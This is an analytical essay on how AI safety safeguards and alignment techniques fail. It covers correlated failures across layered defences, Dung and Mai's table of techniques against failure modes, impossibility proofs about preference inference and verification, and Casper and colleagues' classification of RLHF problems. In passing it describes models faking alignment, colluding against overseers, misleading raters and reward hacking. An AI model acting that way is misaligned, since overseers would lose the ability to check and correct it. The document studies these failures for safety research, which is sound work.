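Later tests have shown that the original evaluations of some language-model safeguards overestimated their robustness. Rando and colleagues classify the obstacles to research by identifying which of seven difficulties affect each of six areas, but they don't propose one mechanism that would explain all the overestimates. Defining success is a problem in all six areas, including unlearning and prompt injection. Research on poisoned training data and backdoors faces all seven difficulties, partly because training a leading model from scratch for comparison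 can cost millions of dollars.

Rando and colleagues also consider the more optimistic views that newer models are harder to attack than older ones, and that the field may seem to have slowed down because it has moved from artificial problems to real ones. They accept that average behaviour may have improved, but they think worst-case behaviour has barely changed. They want researchers who aim to advance scientific understanding to study narrower, precisely defined problems.

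The history of obfuscated gradients supports this advice. Athalye and colleagues could check nine papers in the same way because each had made a fairly precise claim. However, tiny pixel changes were only a simplified model of what real attackers might do, so a clear diagnosis of failures in that setting may not help much with the systems people use.

### Layers and common causes

Developers who can't rely on any one safeguard usually combine several, a strategy called defence in depth. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares these safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but an accident gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly combine safety training with input and output filters and other monitors, but attackers still succeed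 at a high rate.

The value of layering safeguards depends on whether they fail in the same cases. Suppose a system has three layers, each of which fails in 10% of dangerous cases, and harm occurs only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, harm occurs in 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of dangerous cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all three layers fail in the same 10% of cases, and the second and third add no protection.

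Most real systems probably fall somewhere in between. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines common cause failures as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. Suppose that a common cause defeats all three layers 5% of the time, and that otherwise they fail independently. If c is the probability of the common cause and q is each layer's failure rate in the remaining cases, then:

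total failure rate of one layer = c + (1 − c)q

rate at which all three fail = c + (1 − c)q³

For each layer's total failure rate to stay at 10%, q must be about 5.3%. All three layers then fail together 5.01% of the time, about fifty times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Nearly all of these joint failures come from the common cause.

Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce the rate only from 5.01% to 5.00%. Halving the probability of the common cause, with each layer still failing 10% of the time overall, would reduce it to about 2.5%. A developer who doesn't know why the layers fail could easily spend money on the wrong improvement.

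Dung and Mai give a more extreme example with ten layers, each failing 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, ten times as often as a single layer with a 1% failure rate.

### Do separate systems make the same mistakes?

Software engineers once hoped that if different people wrote versions of the same program, the versions would fail independently. The system would run all the versions and take the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this idea with students at two universities. They told the students not to discuss the project and collected 27 programs that decided, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

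Each program gave correct results in more than 99% of a million random test cases, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 127 cases. They did so in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults show how this happened. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Although the programmers worked separately, they named similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

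Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, and they had tested just one fairly small program. But if people at different universities make the same mistakes, there is even more reason to expect language models that share training data or methods to do so.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of tests and 60% on another, at least roughly double the baselines. Two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when both were wrong.

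Voting among models helps less than it would if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that a model used as a judge favours models similar to itself.

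These studies mostly concern ordinary mistakes, so their figures don't directly apply to safety failures. They are still a good reason for a company not to multiply the failure rates of a chatbot and a monitor built from the same model.

### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai ask whether whole approaches to AI alignment share weaknesses of this kind. They consider seven techniques:

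- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judges answers using rules that people have written.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model and hopes that it will do better than its teacher.
- Debate between AI systems.
- Representation engineering, which finds and edits patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
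- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains the world and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification, in which a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems and then trains them on the result, repeating the process to produce a stronger system.

They compare these with seven conditions that might defeat a technique:

- **Cost:** developers can't or won't accept the technique's "safety tax", the expense or loss of performance it involves.
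- **Capability:** AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** early in training, models start pretending to share people's aims.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that are supposed to check one another work together against their overseers.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many unrelated areas.
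- **Evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** a model learns to behave well in training but behaves dangerously in new situations.

In the table below, "yes" means Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable, and a question mark means they consider the answer unclear.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
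|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | ? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | ? | No | ? | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

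RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five weaknesses. All three are affordable because they fit into the usual way of training language models, which is also why they have so many weaknesses in common. A developer who used all three would have three layers of protection, but the same five conditions could defeat them all.

Debate and representation engineering overlap much less, sharing only the risk of dangerous generalisation according to the table. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining them, although nobody has shown that debate works in a state-of-the-art language model. Dung and Mai also like Scientist AI and iterated amplification, but expect private companies to avoid both because of their cost. Publicly funded projects might be more willing to pay for them.

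All but one of the techniques are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai take this as a reason to study how models generalise from alignment training, since progress there could help almost every technique in the table.

### How Dung and Mai judged the entries

Dung and Mai filled in the table by reasoning about how each technique works and drawing on earlier research. They ran no experiments for it and used no scoring rule, and the strength of the evidence varies between entries.

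Some entries follow almost directly from a technique's design. RLHF, for example, uses feedback from many people, so there is no AI evaluator for the model to collude with. Other entries rest on experiments. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment in models trained with RLHF, which shows that RLHF doesn't reliably prevent it. Dung and Mai extend this result to RLAIF by analogy, because it isn't publicly known whether those models had received AI feedback.

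The "no" for debate and deception is based on formal results that honest strategies can win under idealised conditions. Dung and Mai infer from these results that a successful debate could expose a deceptive model. This is weaker support than evidence of debate exposing one in practice.

Their text and table also disagree in places. In the table, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. If the text is right, the technique has four weaknesses instead of two. They call capability a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text but mark it as unclear in the table. They also describe deception as the only weakness of representation engineering in one passage, but add dangerous generalisation in another passage and in the table.

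Dung and Mai call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain" and say that their lists are not exhaustive. They present it to show that such comparisons are possible. That is a fair description, but these disagreements affect the conclusions, because iterated amplification looks promising mainly due to its few weaknesses.

### Objections to the table

Some categories are too broad. The capability column, for example, combines very high ability with sudden jumps in ability. Dung and Mai expect RLHF and debate to fail once AI systems become too capable for people to judge, however gradually that happens. They expect RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation to fail when a new model is far more capable than the one supervising it. Slow progress might therefore defeat RLHF but not weak-to-strong generalisation, even though both are marked "yes" in that column. Splitting the column would make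 their failures look less correlated.

A "yes" also doesn't show how likely a failure is. Suppose a dangerous condition occurs 10% of the time, and each of three techniques then fails half the time. Each technique fails 5% of the time overall. If they fail independently once the condition occurs, all three fail together 1.25% of the time. If they always fail together, the rate is 5%. The table would contain the same three marks in either case. Even 1.25% is a hundred times the rate calculated by treating the 5% failure rates as independent, so a shared condition can matter a great deal without defeating every technique each time.

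Cost doesn't belong with the other six conditions, because a second layer can catch a deceptive model that the first layer missed but can't make the first layer cheaper. In the table, representation engineering and Scientist AI share no definite weakness, but if developers reject Scientist AI as too expensive, they will have only representation engineering. The two techniques might also be hard to combine, because Scientist AI would need a different kind of training.

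The comparison provides little information about the layers that companies already use, because Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and safety evaluations. They think these methods could be valuable because they differ from the seven in the table. That is plausible, but a monitor may still have the same blind spots as the model it monitors.

Developers could measure how much the failures of existing safeguards overlap by running all the layers on the same cases and counting joint failures, as Knight and Leveson did. With 1,000 dangerous cases, the three layers in the earlier example would fail together about once if they were independent and about 50 times with the common cause. Developers would also need to test attacks designed to defeat every layer at once.

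Dung and Mai could reasonably reply that nobody can run such a test on future systems, which worry them most. Very low failure rates are also hard to test. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish independence at the failure rates that life-critical software requires, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify assuming it. If ten layers failed together only once in ten billion cases, a service that handled ten million dangerous requests a day would have one such failure about every 1,000 days, on average.

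## Negative results that are proofs

Butler and Finelli described a limit on what experiments can establish. Other researchers have proved impossibility theorems, which show that, under certain assumptions, no method can solve a given problem as stated.

A small puzzle shows how a proof differs from a failed experiment. Someone thinks of two whole numbers and reveals only that they add up to 10. No method can work out what the numbers were, because 3 and 7 have the same total as 4 and 6. We know this without testing any methods, and it holds even for methods nobody has invented yet. Redwood's experiment, by contrast, tested one version of adversarial training and didn't rule out the others. But a proof no longer applies if its assumptions change. If the person adds that one of the numbers is 3, the other must be 7.

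### Five reasons why a problem may have no solution

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects 44 results from logic, economics, control theory and AI research. It sorts them by mechanism, meaning the reason no solution exists, and by domain. The symbolic domain covers formal mathematical models, and the data domain covers systems that learn from observations.

| Mechanism | Why no method succeeds | Example | Domain |
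|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Logical rules can't reach every truth | Rice's theorem: no procedure can decide how every program behaves | Symbolic |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce identical data | Behaviour alone doesn't reveal a person's preferences | Data |
| Induction | Limited experience fits too many possible rules | No free lunch theorem: averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well | Data |
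| Tradeoffs | Desirable properties conflict | Arrow's theorem: no voting system can combine people's rankings and meet every condition on a short list | Symbolic |
| Intractability | A solution would take too much time, memory or other resources | No-flattening theorems: a shallow neural network can need far more parameters to imitate a deep one | Data |

In practice only deduction and tradeoffs have examples in both domains, so the domain adds little information about the other three.

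A separate column records whether each claim has a proof, and all five examples above do. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark 31 of the 44 entries as proven (a few under stated conditions) and five as proven without full rigour. They mark seven as unproven, and one as proven in one version and unproven in another. The unproven entries include Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure of success tends to stop working once people optimise for it. The column is useful because researchers also call problems fundamental when they have only informal arguments for them.

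Even a "yes" in the column needs careful reading. The no free lunch theorem assumes that all possible problems are equally likely, but some learning methods can outperform others once a researcher knows something about the problem. Yampolskiy's own claim that humanity can't safely control a superior intelligence while benefiting from it is one of the five less rigorous entries. According to the survey, the proof covers only explicit control, in which a system takes every command literally, and depends on a paradox similar to the order "disobey this order". The same proof would show that people can't control each other or even themselves. Since people do have useful amounts of self-control, the proof must use a much stricter sense of "control" than most readers do.

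### Why behaviour doesn't reveal preferences

One way to make an AI system serve people is to have it infer what they want by watching what they do, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Most methods assume that people choose the best option apart from random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an AI could infer a person's preferences without already knowing how rational that person is.

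They describe a person with three mathematical objects. The reward R gives every action in every situation a score from −1 to 1. The policy π lists what the person would do in each situation. The planner p turns a reward into a policy, and it contains all of the person's reasoning skills and biases:

π = p(R)

Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the AI already knows the person's whole policy, so watching the person for longer would give it no new information. The AI still has to split that policy into two unknowns, as in the puzzle about the total.

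Suppose that Dana always orders cake instead of salad. Each row of this table explains her behaviour perfectly:

| How Dana chooses | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What she orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Cake |
| Always orders cake, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Cake |
| Adds 0.5 to anything sugary, then picks the higher total | 0.3 | 0.6 | Cake |

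An assistant that accepted the first row would bring Dana cake, and one that accepted the second would keep cake away from her. The third row gives an assistant no reason to do anything. In the fourth, Dana would be better off with salad but gives in to temptation, so an assistant that accepted it would help her resist.

The first three rows illustrate constructions that work for any policy. To build the first, give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and pair it with a planner that picks the highest reward. The second reverses both signs. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then:

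(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

The third uses a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. This planner works with any reward, so the policy alone cannot rule out any reward.

The damage from a wrong guess could be large. The regret of a policy is the amount a person loses, by her true reward, because the AI follows that policy instead of the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which applies when the AI has no information about the reward:

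max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

If the worst possible policy could make somebody lose 100 points, then for every policy the AI might choose, there is some reward function under which that policy makes them lose at least 50.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. They then compare the odd pairs in the first three rows with every other pair.

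Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns any program that describes a pair into one that generates the behaviour, so no pair can have a much shorter description than the behaviour itself. The three odd pairs come close to this minimum because each can be built by adding a few instructions to a program for the behaviour. If Dana's full policy takes 1,000,000 bits to describe and each set of extra instructions takes 100, then every pair takes at least 999,900 bits and the odd pairs take at most 1,000,100. The correct pair might be the shortest, but by at most 200 bits.

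Simplicity is an equally poor guide to whether Dana wants something or its opposite. Adding one short instruction to a description of the correct planner and reward reverses the signs of both, and the resulting pair produces the same behaviour.

Both results assume that these instructions are short in the chosen programming language and that small differences in length are unimportant. The second assumption is debatable because a common version of the simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so a ten-bit difference makes one pair about 1,000 times as likely as another. But changing the language can add or remove that many bits, so it would be risky to let such a small difference decide what an AI should want for someone.

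Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the odd ones, although Brcic and Yampolskiy list the whole result, including this conjecture, as proven. The reasonable pair has to specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even for one person over time.

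These arguments are weaker than the proofs. Human behaviour is complicated too, so a very complicated planner and reward might still be the shortest way to generate it. Similar reasoning would count against using simplicity to find the laws of physics, because someone could always write "laws" that just list everything that has happened. Still, the proofs about near-ties don't depend on the conjecture, and near-ties matter more for preferences than for physics. As *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, if two physical theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one people use. But an AI that acts on Dana's behalf must use the reward itself, and the opposite reward would lead it to do the opposite.

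Other definitions of simplicity don't solve the problem. The planner that ignores its input still has a short, fast program if running time counts as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three odd pairs, but it could still allow a new pair whose planner ignores the reward in half of all situations and maximises an artificial one in the rest.

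### Assumptions that make the inference possible

Under the theorem, an AI can still infer preferences if its designers add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree.

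The usual assumption is that people are rational apart from random slips. It is strong enough to give an answer, but the answer is often wrong. A learning system that relied on it would treat Dana's weakness for sugar as a preference for cake. Armstrong and Mindermann think a milder version is promising, in which the system starts from this assumption and then adjusts its planner to fit someone with systematic biases.

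Looking inside the person's reasoning might also help. In one of their examples, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning differs. To use that difference, an observer must know which part of Alice's brain represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner, and that takes further assumptions.

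Asking people what they want still requires assumptions. If Dana says she wishes she had ordered salad, her statement is one more piece of behaviour, and it counts as evidence of a mistake only if the AI assumes that people usually mean such things. Reinforcement learning from human feedback similarly assumes that raters mostly choose the answers they prefer. That assumption is reasonable. The theorem shows that the method's success depends partly on an assumption that data about behaviour can't confirm, but it doesn't show that the method fails.

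### What Rice's theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem is about properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever prints the word "launch". If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof uses the halting problem. In the 1930s, Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for whether a program will ever print the word "launch". To find out whether program P stops on some input, she could write a new program that silently runs P on that input and then prints "launch". The new program prints the word if and only if P stops, so her checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

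*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies this reasoning to AI. It describes a verifier that receives a model's code and a program that judges whether an output is acceptable, and must decide whether the model's output is acceptable for every input. The paper proves that no verifier can do this for all models.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular AI system is safe, though some people conclude that it does. The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but engineers need a proof only for the program they intend to use, and they can write that program to make the proof easier. For example, anyone can prove that a program that ignores its input and always prints "no" will never print "launch". The theorem also doesn't cover properties of a program's text or structure. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence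 (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting.

However, not every safe program has a proof of safety. If every program could be proved either safe or unsafe in some reliable formal system, a computer could search through all possible proofs until it found the right one. That search would be the general procedure that Rice's theorem rules out. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to reach a similar conclusion, that an AI could be safe even though nobody could prove it within a given formal system. A developer who builds an AI first and looks for a proof afterwards may therefore never find one.

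*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) studies neural networks that learn to carry out exact procedures on a grid of unlimited size. It proves that no general algorithm can take two such systems and calculate an input length at which testing can stop because agreement up to that point guarantees agreement on all longer inputs. Proofs were still possible in particular cases. The researchers extracted small, explicit controllers from trained networks, verified each one, and worked out the conditions under which a proof about a controller also applies to the network it came from.

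A network that runs once, for a fixed number of steps, isn't a general program, so checking it is possible in principle, but it may take too long. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies the problem of deciding whether any input in a given region leads to an output in a forbidden region, for networks with only four neurons in each layer. This problem is NP-complete, which means that someone who has a bad input can quickly confirm it, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one. If each neuron can be on or off, a network with 40 neurons has up to 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) patterns to consider. Some networks are much easier to check than this worst case.

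Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, summarises two more results of this kind. Agarwal showed in 2026 that for feed-forward networks, verifying a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and that for systems that can run any program, it is impossible in general. Yao found in 2025 that checking a strict safety requirement is similarly hard in certain settings. Großmann says that these are worst-case results and don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

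Some preprints claim far more. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) claims that its theorem leaves "no computational escape routes" for AI safety. A universal approximator is a kind of model that can, with suitable settings, imitate any function in a very broad class. That class includes harmful functions, but this doesn't make every such model harmful. The preprint also lists automated safety verification as impossible, which is true of a checker that must work on all programs but not of checks on particular programs.

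Brcic and Yampolskiy think that deductive limits and our incomplete knowledge of the physical world rule out a 100% guarantee of safety, but that probabilistic guarantees are still attainable. They leave open how high a probability would be enough.

### Recent limits on agreement, filtering and trust

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, calculated how many messages people and AI systems might need to exchange before they agreed on how good the outcome of a task would be. He assumes that everyone is perfectly rational, has unlimited computing power and knows what information the others began with. But they may start with different beliefs about how likely each situation is. For one person, one AI and one task, the number of messages they need is at most proportional to:

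D + 1/(ε²δ²)

D is the number of possible states of the task, ε is the disagreement they will tolerate, and δ is the chance they will accept of disagreeing by more than ε. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000. But a task described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, and one described by 40 has about a trillion, so D soon becomes much larger than the second term. If the two had started with the same beliefs, the whole expression could be replaced by 1/(δε²), from an earlier result by Aaronson, which gives 1,000 for a task of any size.

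This formula is an upper limit, so the participants may need fewer messages. But Nayebi also proves a lower bound, showing that no method can avoid heavy communication when the number of tasks or participants grows exponentially. Limited computing power and unclear messages make alignment exponentially harder. He says alignment can be more feasible under certain conditions, and suggests avoiding enormous task spaces and finding coordination methods that work at scale. This gives developers a reason to align a system on a limited set of tasks instead of everything it might ever do.

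According to Großmann, a 2026 proof by Ball and colleagues shows that someone can construct a language model for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. This means that no filter with limited computing power can protect every possible model. The proof relies on a specially constructed model, however, so a filter might still work well on an ordinary chatbot. Ball and colleagues also identified settings in which filtering the outputs would take too much computation.

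Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three properties in the title. An accurate system never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know". A system is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

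In the simplest version of the proof, the AI checks whether programs always stop. Someone writes a program that runs the AI on the program's own code. If the AI answers that the program will stop, the program runs forever; otherwise, it stops at once. Either definite answer would be wrong, so an accurate AI has to answer "don't know", and the program then stops. A person who trusts the AI to be accurate can work this out in advance, and so solve a problem that the AI can't.

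The definition of human-level reasoning is very strict. A system can fail it because of one specially written program, even if it is better than any person at checking ordinary software. Panigrahy and Sharan say looser definitions might allow all three properties together, but they find a similar limit for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers.

Proofs about combining different people's preferences usually describe tradeoffs. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Qiu, who extended this reasoning to AI alignment. Qiu showed that, under realistic limits on learning, no way of combining preferences can satisfy certain natural conditions of fairness and independence at once. Developers can still combine preferences if they drop or weaken one of the conditions. Großmann agrees that people can build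 useful systems despite conflicting objectives, but points out that somebody has to keep deciding which objectives take priority.

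## Classifying by cause: poor execution, repairable fault or limit of the approach

A proof states its assumptions, so anyone can check which of them matter, but researchers rarely list all the assumptions behind an experiment. An engineer who tests a safety technique is also testing her code, data, model size and dozens of settings she chose. If the test fails, the fault may lie in the technique or in any of these, and she can't tell which from the result alone.

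The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty early in the twentieth century, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later argued that it affects all knowledge. Philosophers call it the Duhem-Quine problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with two planets. When Newton's theory failed to predict the orbit of Uranus, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit didn't fit the theory either, so they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and nobody could explain the discrepancy until Einstein developed general relativity.

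Duhem hoped that scientists' "good sense" would tell them when to give up a hypothesis. But when the orbits of Uranus and Mercury didn't match Newtonian predictions, astronomers sensibly proposed an unseen planet in each case, and only the one proposed to explain Uranus's orbit turned out to exist.

### Failures of theory and failures of implementation

*Essence of program theory* describes a rough distinction used in evaluating social programmes, between implementation failure, in which staff don't carry out a programme properly, and theory failure, in which they do and it still doesn't work. A policy of handing out apples might fail because the apples were unripe or because nobody ate them, and neither would show that apples are useless.

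Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland (1976), in *Evaluation Research*, reproduce a more exact version by Suchman. A programme's activity is meant to set off a causal process that brings about the desired effect. The programme has failed if the activity doesn't set off the process, and the theory has failed if the process occurs without the effect.

The same model applies to safety techniques. Suppose a company tries to reduce misuse of its chatbot by training it on thousands of refusals so that it will recognise dangerous requests. If the chatbot still can't recognise them, the training went wrong. If it recognises nearly all of them but people get the same help by splitting each request into harmless pieces, the company's idea about how to prevent misuse was wrong.

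One of the programmes that Chatterjee and colleagues discuss shows how easily people could mistake poor execution for a limit of the approach. A county in Florida set up a scheme to coordinate care for patients leaving state mental hospitals. Later, 46.9% of its patients went back to hospital, compared with 38.5% in a similar county without the scheme. The study could hardly show whether prompt, coordinated care works, because only 36.3% of the scheme's patients had contact with a community service within a month of leaving hospital, compared with 81.3% in the other county.

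Chatterjee and colleagues don't think poor execution completely excuses a theory. If a theory predicts that a coordinator will bring services together and this doesn't happen, that is some reason to doubt the theory. A training method that works only after an expert has spent months adjusting it has a similar problem, because most people will use it badly and that is partly a flaw in the method.

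Measuring the steps between an intervention and its outcome can settle many of these cases. *Theory-Driven Process Evaluation of the SHINE Trial* (Mbuya, Jones and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial of hygiene and infant feeding programmes in Zimbabwe. The researchers planned to measure the children's growth, but also what the village health workers knew, whether they made their visits, what mothers learned and what mothers then did. The paper also cites an earlier trial in four countries that gave young children either daily meat or fortified cereal and found no difference in growth. Researchers checked the visits, the food deliveries and how much the children ate, and found no differences in these either, which made the null result more credible because poor delivery could no longer explain it.

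Without such checks, researchers risk what *We start where we are* calls a Type III error, which means blaming an intervention for a null result that poor implementation caused. *Designing theoretically-informed implementation interventions* adds a case between the two kinds of failure, in which a theory is sound but wrong for the setting. An example is using a theory about individual doctors' decisions to fix a clinic's appointment system. Some failures of sparse autoencoders may be like this, if the autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at detecting known ones.

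### How much a failure should lower confidence

Bayes' rule shows how much the quality of execution matters. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being sound. Sound ideas fail 20% of the time when researchers execute them well and 90% of the time when they execute them badly. Unsound ideas fail 95% of the time either way. If f is the failure rate for sound ideas, the chance that an idea is sound after one failure is:

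P(sound | failure) = 0.30 × f / (0.30 × f + 0.70 × 0.95)

With good execution, f is 0.20, and a failed result lowers the chance that the idea is sound from 30% to about 8%. With bad execution, f is 0.90 and the chance falls only to about 29%, so the time and money spent on the experiment yield almost no evidence about the idea.

Repeating a poorly executed test doesn't tell us much more about whether an idea is sound. After ten independent bad attempts that all fail, the idea still has about a 20% chance of being sound, which is higher than its chance after a single good attempt fails. A long list of failures can therefore be weak evidence against an idea if nobody tested it properly.

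Good execution probably makes a sound idea more likely to succeed. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* cites a study of a parent training programme that significantly improved parenting when staff followed the design closely and had a much smaller effect when they didn't. Nobody knows how often sound safety ideas fail, however.

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argued that probability theory constrains how scientists should divide the blame among several hypotheses. Strevens (2001) objects, in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think Duhem's problem has no solution. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo argues that the Bayesian calculation only reconstructs the problem, and that scientists often solve it by testing the background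 assumptions separately from the main hypothesis.

The example supports her. Someone who began 80% sure that the idea was sound would still be about 46% sure after the well-executed failure, while the first person would be 8% sure. Bayes' rule can't be used to determine whose starting figure was sensible, but it gives both people a reason to find out how well the researchers executed the experiment, which they can investigate.

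### Sorting the problems of human feedback

Even when developers execute a technique well, it may have a fault. They then need to know whether they can repair it or should change their approach. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, answered this question for 23 problems with one widely used technique. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps:

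1. **Feedback.** People look at a model's answers and, in the commonest version, say which of two they prefer.
2. **Reward model.** A second model learns to predict these preferences by giving each answer a score. A common formula for the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the scores. With scores of 2 and 1, the chance is about 73%.
3. **Policy.** The policy is the model that answers users. Reinforcement learning adjusts it to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

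Casper and colleagues sorted the problems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) by step, with a small extra group for problems that come from training the reward model and policy together. They called a problem tractable if better methods could reasonably address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Developers can still reduce a fundamental problem, but they need other safety measures to make up for what remains.

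| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 |
| Policy | 4 | 2 |
| Joint training | 2 | 0 |

The problems with reward models can occur even when the human feedback is good, and the problems with policies can occur even when the reward model accurately reflects what people think. A company that hires better raters will therefore still face the problems further down the table.

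One problem is that raters may not see everything they need to judge. In an earlier experiment, people watched flat images of a robotic hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as grasping it. Casper and colleagues call this problem tractable because developers can give raters all the information available to the policy, although it may be hard to present clearly.

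Another is mode collapse, in which training makes a model give much the same answer again and again. They call it tractable because, where variety matters, developers could use forms of reinforcement learning that aim for a chosen spread of answers.

The fundamental problems include people's inability to judge difficult work. In one study, people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Because human intelligence is limited, Casper and colleagues think that solving this problem for superhuman models would require abandoning the way RLHF uses human feedback. They also classify reward hacking as fundamental. In reward hacking, a policy earns high scores by exploiting mistakes in the reward model instead of doing what people want. As long as the reward model is imperfect, reinforcement learning may produce a policy that exploits its mistakes.

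### A soft distinction

Casper and colleagues admit that "this distinction is soft" and describe five of their 23 classifications as marginal. One of the five is simple human mistakes, which they call tractable because better working conditions and quality checks would help, even though people will always make some.

Elsewhere, they give nearly the same reason for the opposite conclusion. They call the problem of models misleading their raters fundamental because nobody can fully overcome human fallibility. The two problems do differ, since training rewards a policy for misleading its raters but not for the raters' tiredness. But if being "impossible to eliminate" makes one problem fundamental, they need a further argument for calling the other tractable.

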